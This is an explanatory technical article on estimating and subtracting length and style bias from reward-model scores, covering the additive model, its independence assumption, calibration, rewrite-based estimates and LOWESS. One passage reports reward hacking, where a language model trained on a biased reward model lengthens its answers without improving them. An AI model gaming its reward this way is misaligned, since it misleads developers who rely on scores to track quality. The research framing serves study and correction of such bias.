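# Correcting reward-model scores after training: estimating a bias term and subtracting it

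## Reward models and the features they wrongly reward

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, called a score, as a proxy for human preference. Developers of language models rely on these scores because human judgement is slow and costly. Annotators compare tens of thousands of pairs of responses once, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model can then score any number of new responses. Training a language model using these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

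Reward-model scores often rise with features that accompany good answers without making them good, such as length, bullet points or a confident tone. Post-hoc correction tries to fix this after training by estimating how much of a score comes from such a feature and subtracting that amount, without changing the model's weights.

### Training on pairs

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the network's last internal representation into a number, as Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, describe. Its training data are comparisons. Each one holds a prompt x, a response y⁺ that an annotator chose and a response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores with choices:

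P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and the logistic function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that people choose the first response, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible over N comparisons:

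L = −(1/N) Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

A pair that the model orders correctly with a margin of 3 adds about 0.05 to the loss. A pair that it orders incorrectly by the same margin adds about 3.05, so large-margin mistakes dominate the loss.

Each term depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If we add an amount a(x) to every score, where a(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels. The data therefore determine the reward only up to such a shift, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) start their analysis from this fact in *Reward Bias Substitution*. In the simplest Bradley-Terry setting, with one list of items and no prompts, the data leave a single constant undetermined, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes it by requiring the scores to sum to zero. A reward model trained on comparisons within prompts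 has one undetermined constant for every prompt.

Scores for different prompts share no common zero, so a 4.1 for a recipe and a 2.3 for a proof do not show that the recipe is the better answer. One network produces both numbers, so they are hardly random, but nothing in the loss ties them to a common scale, because ordinary preference data only compare responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons across prompts, and these would link the scores. Without them, pooling scores from many prompts to estimate a bias is a problem.

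### What developers do with the scores

One use of reward models is ranking language models. Each language model answers the same prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the language models are ranked by their average scores. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank 184 language models this way. The undetermined constants in the scores don't affect the ranking, since they add the same amount to every language model's average.

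Reward models are also used to label preference pairs cheaply for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on these pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with no reward model in the training loop. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) took five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts and labelled the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

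Best-of-N needs no training. The language model generates N responses to one prompt, and the user keeps the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning makes the heaviest demands on the scores. The language model generates responses, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) or GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) changes its weights to increase

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

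The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, on the distance between the model in training, π, and its starting point, π_ref. DPO labelling and best-of-N depend only on the order of the scores within a prompt, but this objective also depends on the size of the margins. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models that order every pair alike can still produce different language models.

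### How a shortcut gets in

Annotators are usually asked to choose the more informative response, which tends to be longer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the usual cause of length bias. If the longer response wins more often than not, a reward model can lower its training loss by scoring longer responses higher, and length is far easier to detect than correctness. More comparisons of the same kind may not help, because many different reward functions fit the same choices equally well.

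Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such imbalances in 2,500 examples from the Skywork preference data, a collection behind many open reward models. They found a modest preference for list formatting and technical jargon. When only one of the two responses had the feature, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time for lists and 54.4% for jargon. To test how reward models respond to such features, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness) while keeping the rest of the content. On these rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12), while their correlation with a strong reward model's choices was positive (+0.36).

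A very small share of bad labels can make a reward model favor certain formatting. Li and colleagues added two kinds of false preference pairs to a set of 71,600. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a response with bold type was labeled better than the identical response without it, and in 1.4%, a list version was labeled better than the same response without a list. The resulting reward model scored the bold version higher in 89.0% of tests and the list version higher in 92.5%, compared with 49.0% and 52.5% without the added pairs. The likely reason is that the two responses in each added pair differ only in format, so the model can lower its loss on them only by rewarding the format.

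The same researchers also trained a standard reward model on Skywork pairs in which the chosen texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, where a token is a word or piece of a word). Its scores still correlated with length at 0.533 on a separate test set. Comparing average lengths in the training data is therefore a poor test for length bias, and one has to examine the model's scores.

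### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of tests. *RewardBench* (2024) has chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and measures how often a reward model scores the chosen one higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new human prompts and, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), sets one chosen response against three rejected ones in five of its six subsets. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can tell a right answer from a subtly wrong one. The right answer has the richer style (longer, more formatting) on its Easy split, the styles are equal on the Normal split, and the wrong answer has the richer style on the Hard split. AlpacaEval tests language models instead of reward models. An automated judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its length-controlled win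 rate is a regression estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

A high RewardBench score does not guarantee a useful reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate highly with downstream performance. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, and some of that drop must come from the format, since guessing yields 25% with the new version's four responses and 50% with the original's two.

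### Biases in current reward models

Length bias has been known since the early years of RLHF. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement RLHF produced with the reward models of that period, a result Huang and colleagues cite. Developers have since cleaned their data and changed their training, and the question is how much length bias remains.

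Results on RM-Bench suggest that style strongly influences reward-model scores. Shinoda and colleagues tested INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the leading model on RewardBench in December 2025. Its accuracy was 92.8% on the Easy split, 79.7% on Normal and 52.4% on Hard, where style favours the wrong answer and guessing would score 50%.

In *BiasReducer* (September 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues obtained almost the same figure on the Hard split, an average of 52.5% across five smaller reward models, two of which scored below 50%. They also built a test from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. It contains 1,000 pairs in which the voter chose the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The five reward models agreed with the voter in 32.8% of cases on average, and the most recent, a Skywork-Reward-V2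 model built on Qwen3, agreed in only 22.9%. Selecting pairs this way also collects careless votes against good long answers, so these figures probably overstate the bias, but they are low even so.

Reward models can also penalise length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and an older one from 2023 built on the DeBERTa network. For a set of school mathematics problems, they had a language model write a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with or without padding, but none of the five did. The DeBERTa model scored padded correct answers above incorrect ones at a high rate, although it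 was at chance with answers of normal length. Several of the newer models penalised padding so heavily that a short incorrect answer could outscore a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the bias towards long answers.

They also found that the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that penalise padding, correlate positively with length (0.267) on the varied responses of RewardBench 2. The two results are compatible, since longer responses to real prompts may contain more content. A raw correlation between score and length can therefore have the opposite sign to the bias measured in a controlled comparison.

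Other features show similar effects in the same five models:

- Opening a correct answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.
- The position of the correct option in a list shifted results by between 2% and 28%.
- Scores correlated weakly with how typical a text was of a particular language model's writing, at about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for single models.
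- When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, it sided with the user in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. The DeBERTa model was the worst, but one of the newer ones reached 58.3%.

A higher score for some feature is not necessarily an error. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models favoured the list version of an answer in 89.5% of cases, but reward models disagreed with the human majority about lists only about 15% of the time, because people liked them too. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50% of the time. Whether a feature is spurious depends on what people value in the response, so researchers need some view of what people value before they subtract a feature's effect from the score.

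Small biases in a reward model's scores grow once a language model trains on those scores. This leads to reward hacking, in which the trained model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model, without getting better. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, against an uncorrected reward model based on Mistral-7B. Its answers grew by about a fifth, from 274 to 331 words on average. Their quality barely improved, from 4.24 to 4.29 on a scale from 1 to 10, as rated by a single automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5. Llama-3.2-3B's answers grew less, from 301 to 318 words, and their quality improved somewhat more, from 3.85 to 4.02.

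### Where a bias can be treated

Developers can correct for a wrongly rewarded feature by changing the data, the training or the finished scores. They can change the comparisons in the data, for instance by adding pairs in which the padded or flattering response loses. In training, they can change the loss or the architecture so that the reward model relies less on the feature, or change the later reinforcement learning. Changes to the data or training can be fundamental, but they require new data, new training runs or both, and a team that has downloaded someone else's reward model may not have the means for either.

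Correcting the finished scores requires much less. Huang and colleagues' method needs only a batch of scored responses and a measurement of the feature, and it processes 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on a single CPU. This kind of post-hoc correction depends on an assumption about how quality and bias combine in a score.

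## The additive model and what it assumes

Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 to the score for every character of a response. A response that is 500 characters longer than its rival then gets a bonus of 1.0. If the rest of the score reflects quality, anyone who knows the rate of 0.002 can subtract the bonus and keep the quality. Huang and colleagues generalise this idea by writing the score as a sum:

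r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(c)

Here r* is the underlying reward, the part of the score worth keeping, and b(c) is the bias term, where c is the value of the spurious feature in response y. The bias term depends on nothing but c, so a poem and a proof of 2,000 characters get the same bonus. The margin between two responses to one prompt splits in the same way:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [ r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) ] + [ b(c₁) − b(c₂) ]

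Post-hoc correction estimates the bias term, b, and subtracts it. Only differences between values of b matter, so an error that shifts them all by the same amount does no harm.

The equation holds for any function b, because we can subtract b from the scores and call the remainder r*. It constrains the data only when we add assumptions about r* and b.

### Three assumptions

The most important assumption is independence. It says that the expected true margin is zero whatever the feature values of the two responses:

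E[ r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) | c(y₁) = c₁, c(y₂) = c₂ ] = 0, for all c₁ and c₂

Among all pairs in which one response has 2,000 characters and the other has 500, some of the longer responses are better and some are worse. The additive model assumes that these differences in quality average out to zero. The order of the two responses must not depend on which one the annotators chose, because if the chosen response always came first, the expected margin would be positive by construction.

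The other two assumptions make estimation possible. Density means that the data contain enough responses at every feature value of interest. Smoothness (Lipschitz continuity, in mathematical terms) means that b changes slowly with c, so that for some constant K

|b(c₁) − b(c₂)| ≤ K · |c₁ − c₂|

Few responses are exactly 1,437 characters long, but a large data set may contain hundreds between 1,400 and 1,480. If b hardly changes over that range, their average score is a fair estimate for all of them. A reward model that gave sharply lower scores to every response above some length would violate the smoothness assumption near that length.

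### What the scores can identify

Under the additive model, the average score of all responses with feature value c is

E[ r | c ] = m(c) + b(c), where m(c) = E[ r* | c ]

The new term m(c) is the average quality of responses with that feature value. (If the responses answer many different prompts, the prompts' arbitrary constants enter the average too.) Huang and colleagues use this average as their estimate of the bias term and fit it with locally weighted regression. Subtracting it from the score gives

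r − E[ r | c ] = r* − m(c)

This removes the whole bias term, but it also removes m(c). The corrected score measures how good a response is compared with other responses of the same length. If m(c) is the same at every length, as independence implies, the corrected score ranks responses exactly as r* does. If m(c) rises with length, the corrected score leaves out the amount by which long responses are better on average.

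More data cannot solve this problem, because adding any function h(c) to m and subtracting it from b leaves every score unchanged. More scored responses would give a more precise estimate of the sum of m and b, but would not show how to divide it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the fitted curve as bias by assuming that reward and feature are independent. A correction can therefore reduce the correlation between score and length to zero without having isolated the bias.

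An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the bias is 0.002 per character, as before, and true quality also rises by 0.001 per character on average, because longer responses tend to contain more. Response A is 500 characters longer than response B and truly better by 0.4.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | given | 0.4 |
| Bias in A's favour | 500 × 0.002 | 1.0 |
| Raw margin | 0.4 + 1.0 | 1.4 |
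| Estimated bias | 500 × (0.002 + 0.001) | 1.5 |
| Corrected margin | 1.4 − 1.5 | −0.1 |

The raw score exaggerates A's lead but picks the right winner. The corrected score picks B, which is an overcorrection. A is better by only 0.4, while a typical response with 500 extra characters would be better by 0.5, so the correction penalizes A for being slightly worse than is typical for its length.

Even so, the same correction can be worth making. If A were truly worse by 0.4, the raw margin would be 0.6, which wrongly ranks A higher, and the corrected margin would be −0.9, which correctly ranks it lower. For pairs with this difference in length, the raw score gets the order wrong when the true margin is between −1.0 and 0, and the corrected score gets it wrong when the true margin is between 0 and 0.5. Suppose the true margins of such pairs are normally distributed with mean 0.5. If the standard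 deviation is 1, the raw score misorders 24% of pairs and the corrected score 19%. If it is 0.5, the raw score misorders 16% and the corrected score 34%. The correction helps when quality varies a lot for reasons unrelated to length, and hurts when length is a good guide to quality.

### Independence in the test data

The assumption fails in the data that Huang and colleagues used to test their method. The shorter response is correct in 60% of RewardBench pairs and in 90% of pairs in Chat Hard, its hardest subset. These figures count pairs, whereas the assumption concerns average margins, but an average margin of zero is hard to imagine with an imbalance as large as Chat Hard's.

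Here quality falls with length, so the estimated bias is too small, the opposite of the error in the worked example. Subtracting this estimate leaves some of the bias in place. Huang and colleagues accept this and write that the ideal correlation between score and length on RewardBench would be slightly negative.

The relation between length and quality also differs between kinds of prompt. Chat Hard is far above the overall figure of 60%, so the rest of the benchmark must be below it. A single curve fitted to all the pairs applies the same correction to every subset, so it can remove too little on one and too much on another. Huang and colleagues note that if every prompt also asked for the most concise answer possible, quality would depend directly on length. (They write that the correlation would be positive, but presumably mean negative.) In the slides for their conference talk, they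 call independence a "critical assumption" and warn that it may not hold for a particular subset of instructions.

A worse case is a reward model like Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which penalises padding even though its scores rise with length across varied responses. In the additive model, its b(c) probably falls with length, but m(c) rises faster than b(c) falls. A correction fitted to those scores would subtract an apparent bonus for length, so the corrected scores would penalise padding even more.

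### Subtracting more or less of the estimate

Huang and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a calibration constant γ that scales the estimated bias b̂ before subtraction:

corrected margin = raw margin − γ · [ b̂(c₁) − b̂(c₂) ]

Setting γ = 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and γ = 1 applies the full correction. In the worked example, γ = 2/3 would reduce the estimated bias from 1.5 to 1.0 and recover the true margin of 0.4. If quality falls with length, γ has to be above 1. For instance, if the bias adds 0.002 per character and quality falls by 0.0006 per character, the estimated slope is 0.0014, and γ has to be about 1.4 to match the bias.

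On RewardBench, the best value of γ for the 33 reward models tested was 1.4. The average gain in accuracy was 2.31 points at γ = 0.6, 2.93 at 1.0, 3.14 at 1.4 and 3.09 at 1.5. The improvement over the full correction (γ = 1.0) is small and came with more risk, since the reward model that fared worst lost 1.03 points at γ = 1.0 and 3.08 at 1.4. The researchers found the best value from accuracy on the test pairs themselves, so 1.4 reflects RewardBench's bias toward short answers and is no guide to other data.

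They then varied γ between 0 and 1.0 while training two language models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with DPO on labels from the corrected scores of two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. Each cell shows the length-controlled win rate in per cent and, after the slash, the trained model's average answer length in characters.

| Language model, reward model | γ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
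| Llama, FsfairX | 41.8 / 2,404 | 42.6 / 2,365 | 46.4 / 2,340 | 48.1 / 2,194 | 50.3 / 2,028 | 51.4 / 1,867 |
| Llama, GRM | 41.0 / 2,438 | 43.5 / 2,375 | 46.4 / 2,303 | 49.8 / 2,194 | 49.6 / 1,986 | 50.5 / 1,858 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 62.8 / 2,365 | 64.0 / 2,321 | 62.7 / 2,570 | 67.6 / 2,028 | 68.9 / 1,725 | 69.5 / 1,798 |
| Gemma, GRM | 63.2 / 2,106 | 67.2 / 2,117 | 67.0 / 1,939 | 67.3 / 1,860 | 68.3 / 1,638 | 70.5 / 1,780 |

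The trend is clear in all four rows, although the steps are uneven, especially for Gemma. The full correction (γ = 1.0) gave the highest win rate every time, but this is weaker evidence for that setting than it looks, because the experiment tested no higher values and the length-controlled win rate also adjusts for length. That measure would largely miss any useful content the trained models lost along with the extra characters.

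γ is useful to someone who already knows roughly how quality and length relate in their data. Because γ is a single number, it rescales the whole curve by the same factor. This can correct the estimate if m(c) is proportional to b(c), but not if, for example, quality rises up to 1,000 characters and then levels off while the bias keeps growing.

### Length as part of quality

The independence assumption fails to the extent that people would defend the preference for long answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) argues that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. It divides the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information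 in the response, measured by conditional entropy, and it grows with the word count.

To separate desirability from information mass, they instructed GPT-4 to write different kinds of answers and had it compare them with its ordinary ones. Answers that repeated the same text three times won fewer than half of the comparisons, despite being three times as long. Illogical, biased or toxic answers also lost when they had about the same information mass as the ordinary answers. When the instructions didn't affect desirability, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. The repetition test is evidence against a large bonus for length itself, but there could still be a small one, since repeated text is annoying enough to outweigh it.

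Hu and colleagues also collected human votes on the AlpacaEval instructions. The table gives win rates in per cent against GPT-4's ordinary answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human votes | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 as judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.81 | 15.96 | 35.16 |
| Be detailed | 61.61 | 65.83 | 54.13 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.70 | 70.16 | 49.37 |

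The uncorrected judge was within about 5 points of the human votes in each row. Length control moved it as much as 24 points away and ranked the third kind of answer below the second, although people preferred the third. Part of the gap is deliberate, since the voters saw the answers at their real lengths. Human voters may also be biased toward long answers. But the result shows that correcting for length can move a judge further from what people choose.

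The same study scored concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise ones the lowest, which is the same order as in the human votes. Hu and colleagues interpret the models' order as length bias, but the identification problem arises here too, in real data, because we can't tell from the order alone whether these reward models are biased.

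Comparing answers of similar length avoids some of the difficulty. If c₁ and c₂ are nearly equal, b(c₁) − b(c₂) is close to zero, and the margin reflects quality without an estimate of b. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval, on this principle. It has reference answers in five 200-word bands, up to 1,000 words, and compares each answer with the reference in its band. Human voters and GPT-4 then differed by only about 1 point. The human win rate of the concise answers rose from 10.81% to 29.56%, which means much of their disadvantage had come from being compared with longer answers.

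Matching can correct comparisons between language models if someone writes the extra reference answers. But it can't be used to determine whether a long answer to a prompt is better than a short one, and reward models are constantly used for that comparison in best-of-N sampling and DPO labeling.

### Estimating the effect by rewriting responses

Another approach is to change the feature and see what happens to the score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a yes-or-no feature on a reward model as an average treatment effect:

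E[ r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) ]

Here y(1) and y(0) are two versions of the same response, identical except that y(1) has the feature and y(0) does not. The usual shortcut, which Reber and colleagues call the naive estimator, is to compare the average score of responses that have the feature with the average score of those that do not. Huang and colleagues subtract the same kind of difference between averages. This difference also includes the effects of every other property correlated with the feature.

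Language models can produce the missing versions. A researcher asks one to make a response longer, or more negative, and to change nothing else, but the model changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typing errors as it rewrites, so the difference in score between the original and the rewrite partly reflects those corrections.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) therefore rewrites each response twice. If a response has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The method then compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have lost the original's typing errors, and unwanted changes like this cancel on average. The estimate is provably unbiased if the unwanted changes follow the same distribution in both directions of rewriting and their effect on the score simply adds to the effects of everything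 else.

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on an effect that should be about zero, that of beginning a film review with a vowel on FsfairX's score. They added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. One review with errors scored −7.6, its rewrite −5.6 and the rewrite of the rewrite −5.6. Comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. As the researchers added more errors, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero and RATE's stayed close to it. In a second test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and varied the mix of reviews so that length correlated more and more with positive reviews. The naive estimate of the length effect changed a lot as the mix changed, while RATE's did not.

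For real reward models, the naive estimator gave much larger length effects than RATE. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement, which is too strong as a general conclusion because RM-Bench also controls the content of its answers and still finds that style can override correctness in leading models. Their result is still a serious warning for post-hoc correction, because much of a fitted curve may reflect properties that merely accompany length. Reber and colleagues also examined an OffsetBias reward model designed to remove biases of FsfairX, including length bias. Its improvement on length was smaller under RATE than under the naive estimate, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

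A correction could estimate its bias term from rewrites instead of averages. In the worked example, rewrites that lengthened responses without improving them would give the true rate of 0.002 per character. Subtracting 1.0 from the raw margin of 1.4 would then leave the correct 0.4. Reber and colleagues use their rewriting method, RATE, only to diagnose reward models, and turning it into a correction would take more work. It gives one number for a yes-or-no feature, so estimating a curve b(c) would require rewrites at several lengths. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs about $60.

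Rewriting responses can also test the additive model. If a yes-or-no feature adds a fixed amount to every score, then adding the feature to responses that lack it should change the score by as much as removing it from responses that have it. Reber and colleagues report that these two effects can differ substantially. For a feature such as length, split into "long" and "short", the effects may differ only because the rewrites changed length by different amounts. Otherwise, the size of the bias depends on the rest of the response, and no single b(c) describes it.

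It is harder to decide what "longer, with nothing else changed" means. A rewriter has to add something, which may be repetition, an example or a missing step in the argument. If the addition is useful, the estimated effect includes reward that the response has earned, and subtracting it would again remove credit for quality. What the rewriter adds depends on the wording of its instruction, so a person still has to decide which kind of extra length deserves no credit.

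Theory is unlikely to remove the need for that decision. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) model a text as generated by hidden factors, some spurious and some not. They prove that, under certain conditions, one can recover the non-spurious factors from data, given a measurable stand-in for the spurious ones, such as length. But they define the non-spurious factors as those statistically independent of the stand-in, so if the stand-in is length, information that grows with length would count as spurious and be removed, as it is when Huang and colleagues subtract an average.

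Their second theorem needs no stand-in and relies on differences between annotators. If each annotator's judgement depends on some of the hidden factors, the method can recover the factors that all of them share. For example, if one annotator responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery, the method recovers accuracy and clarity but not length or flattery. This could correct a bias that only some annotators have, but it would require training a new reward model. Ng and colleagues note that a spurious factor would look the same as a genuine one if every annotator responded to it, so a liking for long answers that all annotators share would stay in the reward.

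## Estimating the bias term from scored responses

If quality does not depend on length, estimating the bias term means fitting a curve that shows how the average score changes with response length. Huang and colleagues tested a fixed length penalty, a local average and locally weighted regression. The penalty uses a rate chosen in advance, while the other two methods estimate the bias from the scores.

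None of these methods needs preference labels or paired responses. Labels are necessary only for tuning the settings by accuracy or checking whether the corrected scores are better than the raw ones.

### The length penalty

A length penalty subtracts the same amount for every character:

corrected score = r(x, y) − α · c

Here c is the number of characters and α is a rate set by hand. Huang and colleagues took α = 0.001 from earlier work, so 1,000 extra characters lower a response's score by one point. The penalty can be applied to a single response, without a batch of data.

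Suppose response A has 1,500 characters and scores 2.6, and response B has 500 characters and scores 1.9. The raw margin is 0.7 in A's favour. The penalty takes 1.5 points from A and 0.5 from B, which leaves A with 1.1 and B with 1.4. The corrected margin is −0.3, so B now scores higher.

If every score is multiplied by ten, all pairs keep their order, so the reward model is exactly as accurate as before. The raw margin becomes 7.0, but the penalty still removes only 1.0 from it, and A wins by 6.0. α would have to be 0.01 to have the same effect as before.

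Real reward models differ in scale by more than this. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of ten models against response length. Nine had scores within about 20 points of zero, while those of Eurus-RM-7b spread over hundreds of points in both directions. The Spearman correlation between its scores and length (a measure of how closely two rankings agree, from −1 to 1) was 0.31 both before and after the penalty. The scores of a reward model trained on the OffsetBias data were almost unrelated to length at first (−0.04), but the penalty gave the model a preference for short responses (−0.30).

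The penalty also did nothing for most of the 46 DPO-based reward models in the study. These are language models trained with DPO, and their score for a response is

log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives the response and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the model before DPO. These logarithms are usually large numbers, so one point per 1,000 characters hardly matters.

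The right α depends on the responses as well as the reward model, because the penalty on a pair grows with the difference in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, so the penalty changes their margins by less than 0.6. Fewer than 40% of the AlpacaEval pairs differ by so little. When Huang and colleagues ranked language models on AlpacaEval, the α that had worked on RewardBench made the ranking from internlm2-7b-reward worse and had no effect on the ranking from Eurus-RM-7b.

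Standardising each reward model's scores is a simple remedy for part of this problem. Huang and colleagues first tried ten values of α between 0.0001 and 0.1 on RewardBench without standardising. The best, 0.001, gave an average gain of 2.18 points over 33 reward models, and some of the other values ruined the scores. When they subtracted the mean from each model's scores and divided by the standard deviation before applying the penalty, the best average gain rose to 2.75 points, against 2.93 for locally weighted regression. Most of the penalty's disadvantage on this benchmark therefore came from the mismatch of scales. The comparison is somewhat biased in the penalty's favour, since they used preference labels from the test itself to find the best α.

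Standardising still assumes that every extra character earns the same bonus. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues object that some earlier remedies reduce length bias without characterising its form. In the plots by Huang and colleagues, the relation between score and length is not linear.

### The local average

The local average replaces the fixed rate with an estimate from the data. For a response of length c, it averages the scores of all responses whose lengths are within a distance d:

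b̂(c) = average of r over all responses with |c′ − c| < d

The correction subtracts the difference b̂(c₁) − b̂(c₂) from the raw margin.

Suppose the responses with about 1,500 characters average 2.2 and those with about 500 characters average 1.0. Response A scores 0.4 above the average for its length and response B scores 0.9 above, so the corrected margin is −0.5 and B wins. If we multiply all scores by ten, the raw margin goes from 0.7 to 7.0 and the corrected margin from −0.5 to −5.0. B still wins, as it would with any positive multiplier.

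| Method | Margin, original scores | Margin, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Length penalty, α = 0.001 | −0.3 | 6.0 |
| Local average | −0.5 | −5.0 |

Choosing d is difficult because the bias should hardly change within the window, which requires a small d, but the window also has to contain enough responses for a stable average. One width rarely suits every length, since a data set may have hundreds of responses near 1,500 characters but only three near 6,000. Huang and colleagues set d by intuition, at a quarter of the average difference in length between paired responses. A preprint by Huang and colleagues gives the whole average difference instead, which makes the window four times as wide. Anyone repeating the experiment has to decide which to use.

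They also left a pair uncorrected if a window contained fewer than ten responses. This avoids estimates based on a handful of scores, but it exempts unusually long responses, for which the bias may be largest. It can also make the rankings inconsistent. Suppose the raw scores rank B above C and C above A, and C is too long to correct. Correcting only the pair of A and B may put A above B, so that A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

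A plain average is also wrong at the ends of the range. The shortest response in a batch has only longer neighbours. If d is 150 characters, the neighbours are evenly spread and the bias is 0.002 per character, they average 75 characters longer, so the estimated bias is 0.15 too high. For the longest response, it is 0.15 too low. The correction then subtracts too much from the shortest responses and too little from the longest, which leaves some of the length bias in place.

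The local average produced the worst result in the study. It reduced the RewardBench score of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, a DPO-based reward model, from 71.5 to 49.9, about chance level. Huang and colleagues do not explain the drop, but they mention that scores from DPO-based models are noisier, partly because some of the reference models are unavailable. Extreme scores are a plausible cause, since a plain average gives them full weight. If nine responses in a window score 5 and a tenth scores −200, the average is −15.5, and subtracting it leaves every response near that length about 20 points too high.

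### LOWESS

Locally weighted regression fits a line to the nearby points, whereas the local average fits a constant. Huang and colleagues used LOWESS (locally weighted scatterplot smoothing), a robust version that Cleveland (1979) introduced in *Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots*. Its inputs are n pairs of length and score, a bandwidth f between 0 and 1, and a number of repetitions. The algorithm finds the height of the curve at cᵢ, the length of response i, as follows.

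1. Take the q = ⌈f · n⌉ responses closest in length to response i. Let hᵢ be the distance to the farthest of them.
2. Give each neighbour j the tricube weight wᵢⱼ = (1 − (|cᵢ − cⱼ| / hᵢ)³)³.
3. Fit a straight line by choosing β₀ and β₁ to minimise Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (rⱼ − β₀ − β₁cⱼ)². The estimated bias is the height of this line at cᵢ, so b̂(cᵢ) = β₀ + β₁cᵢ.
4. After doing this for every response, compute the residuals eᵢ = rᵢ − b̂(cᵢ) and the median s of their absolute values. Give each response a robustness weight δᵢ = (1 − (eᵢ / 6s)²)², or zero if its residual is larger than 6s in either direction.
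5. Fit all the lines again with the weights δⱼ · wᵢⱼ. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the chosen number of repetitions, three in this study, is complete.
6. Subtract the final curve, so that the corrected score is rᵢ − b̂(cᵢ).

The tricube weight falls slowly at first and then quickly. It is 0.95 a quarter of the way to the edge of the window, 0.67 halfway and 0.02 nine-tenths of the way. Responses therefore enter and leave the window with almost no weight, so the curve has no jumps. Because f fixes a share of the data instead of a distance, the window widens where responses are scarce. At the ends of the range, the fitted line follows the slope of the data, which avoids the error that a flat average makes there.

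The robustness weights reduce the influence of extreme scores. A response whose residual equals the median absolute residual keeps 95% of its weight, one at three times the median keeps 56%, and one beyond six times the median has no influence on the curve. In the window with nine scores of 5 and one of −200, the outlier would probably get no weight. LOWESS made one of the 46 DPO-based reward models 3.71 points worse, but none of them had a severe drop in performance.

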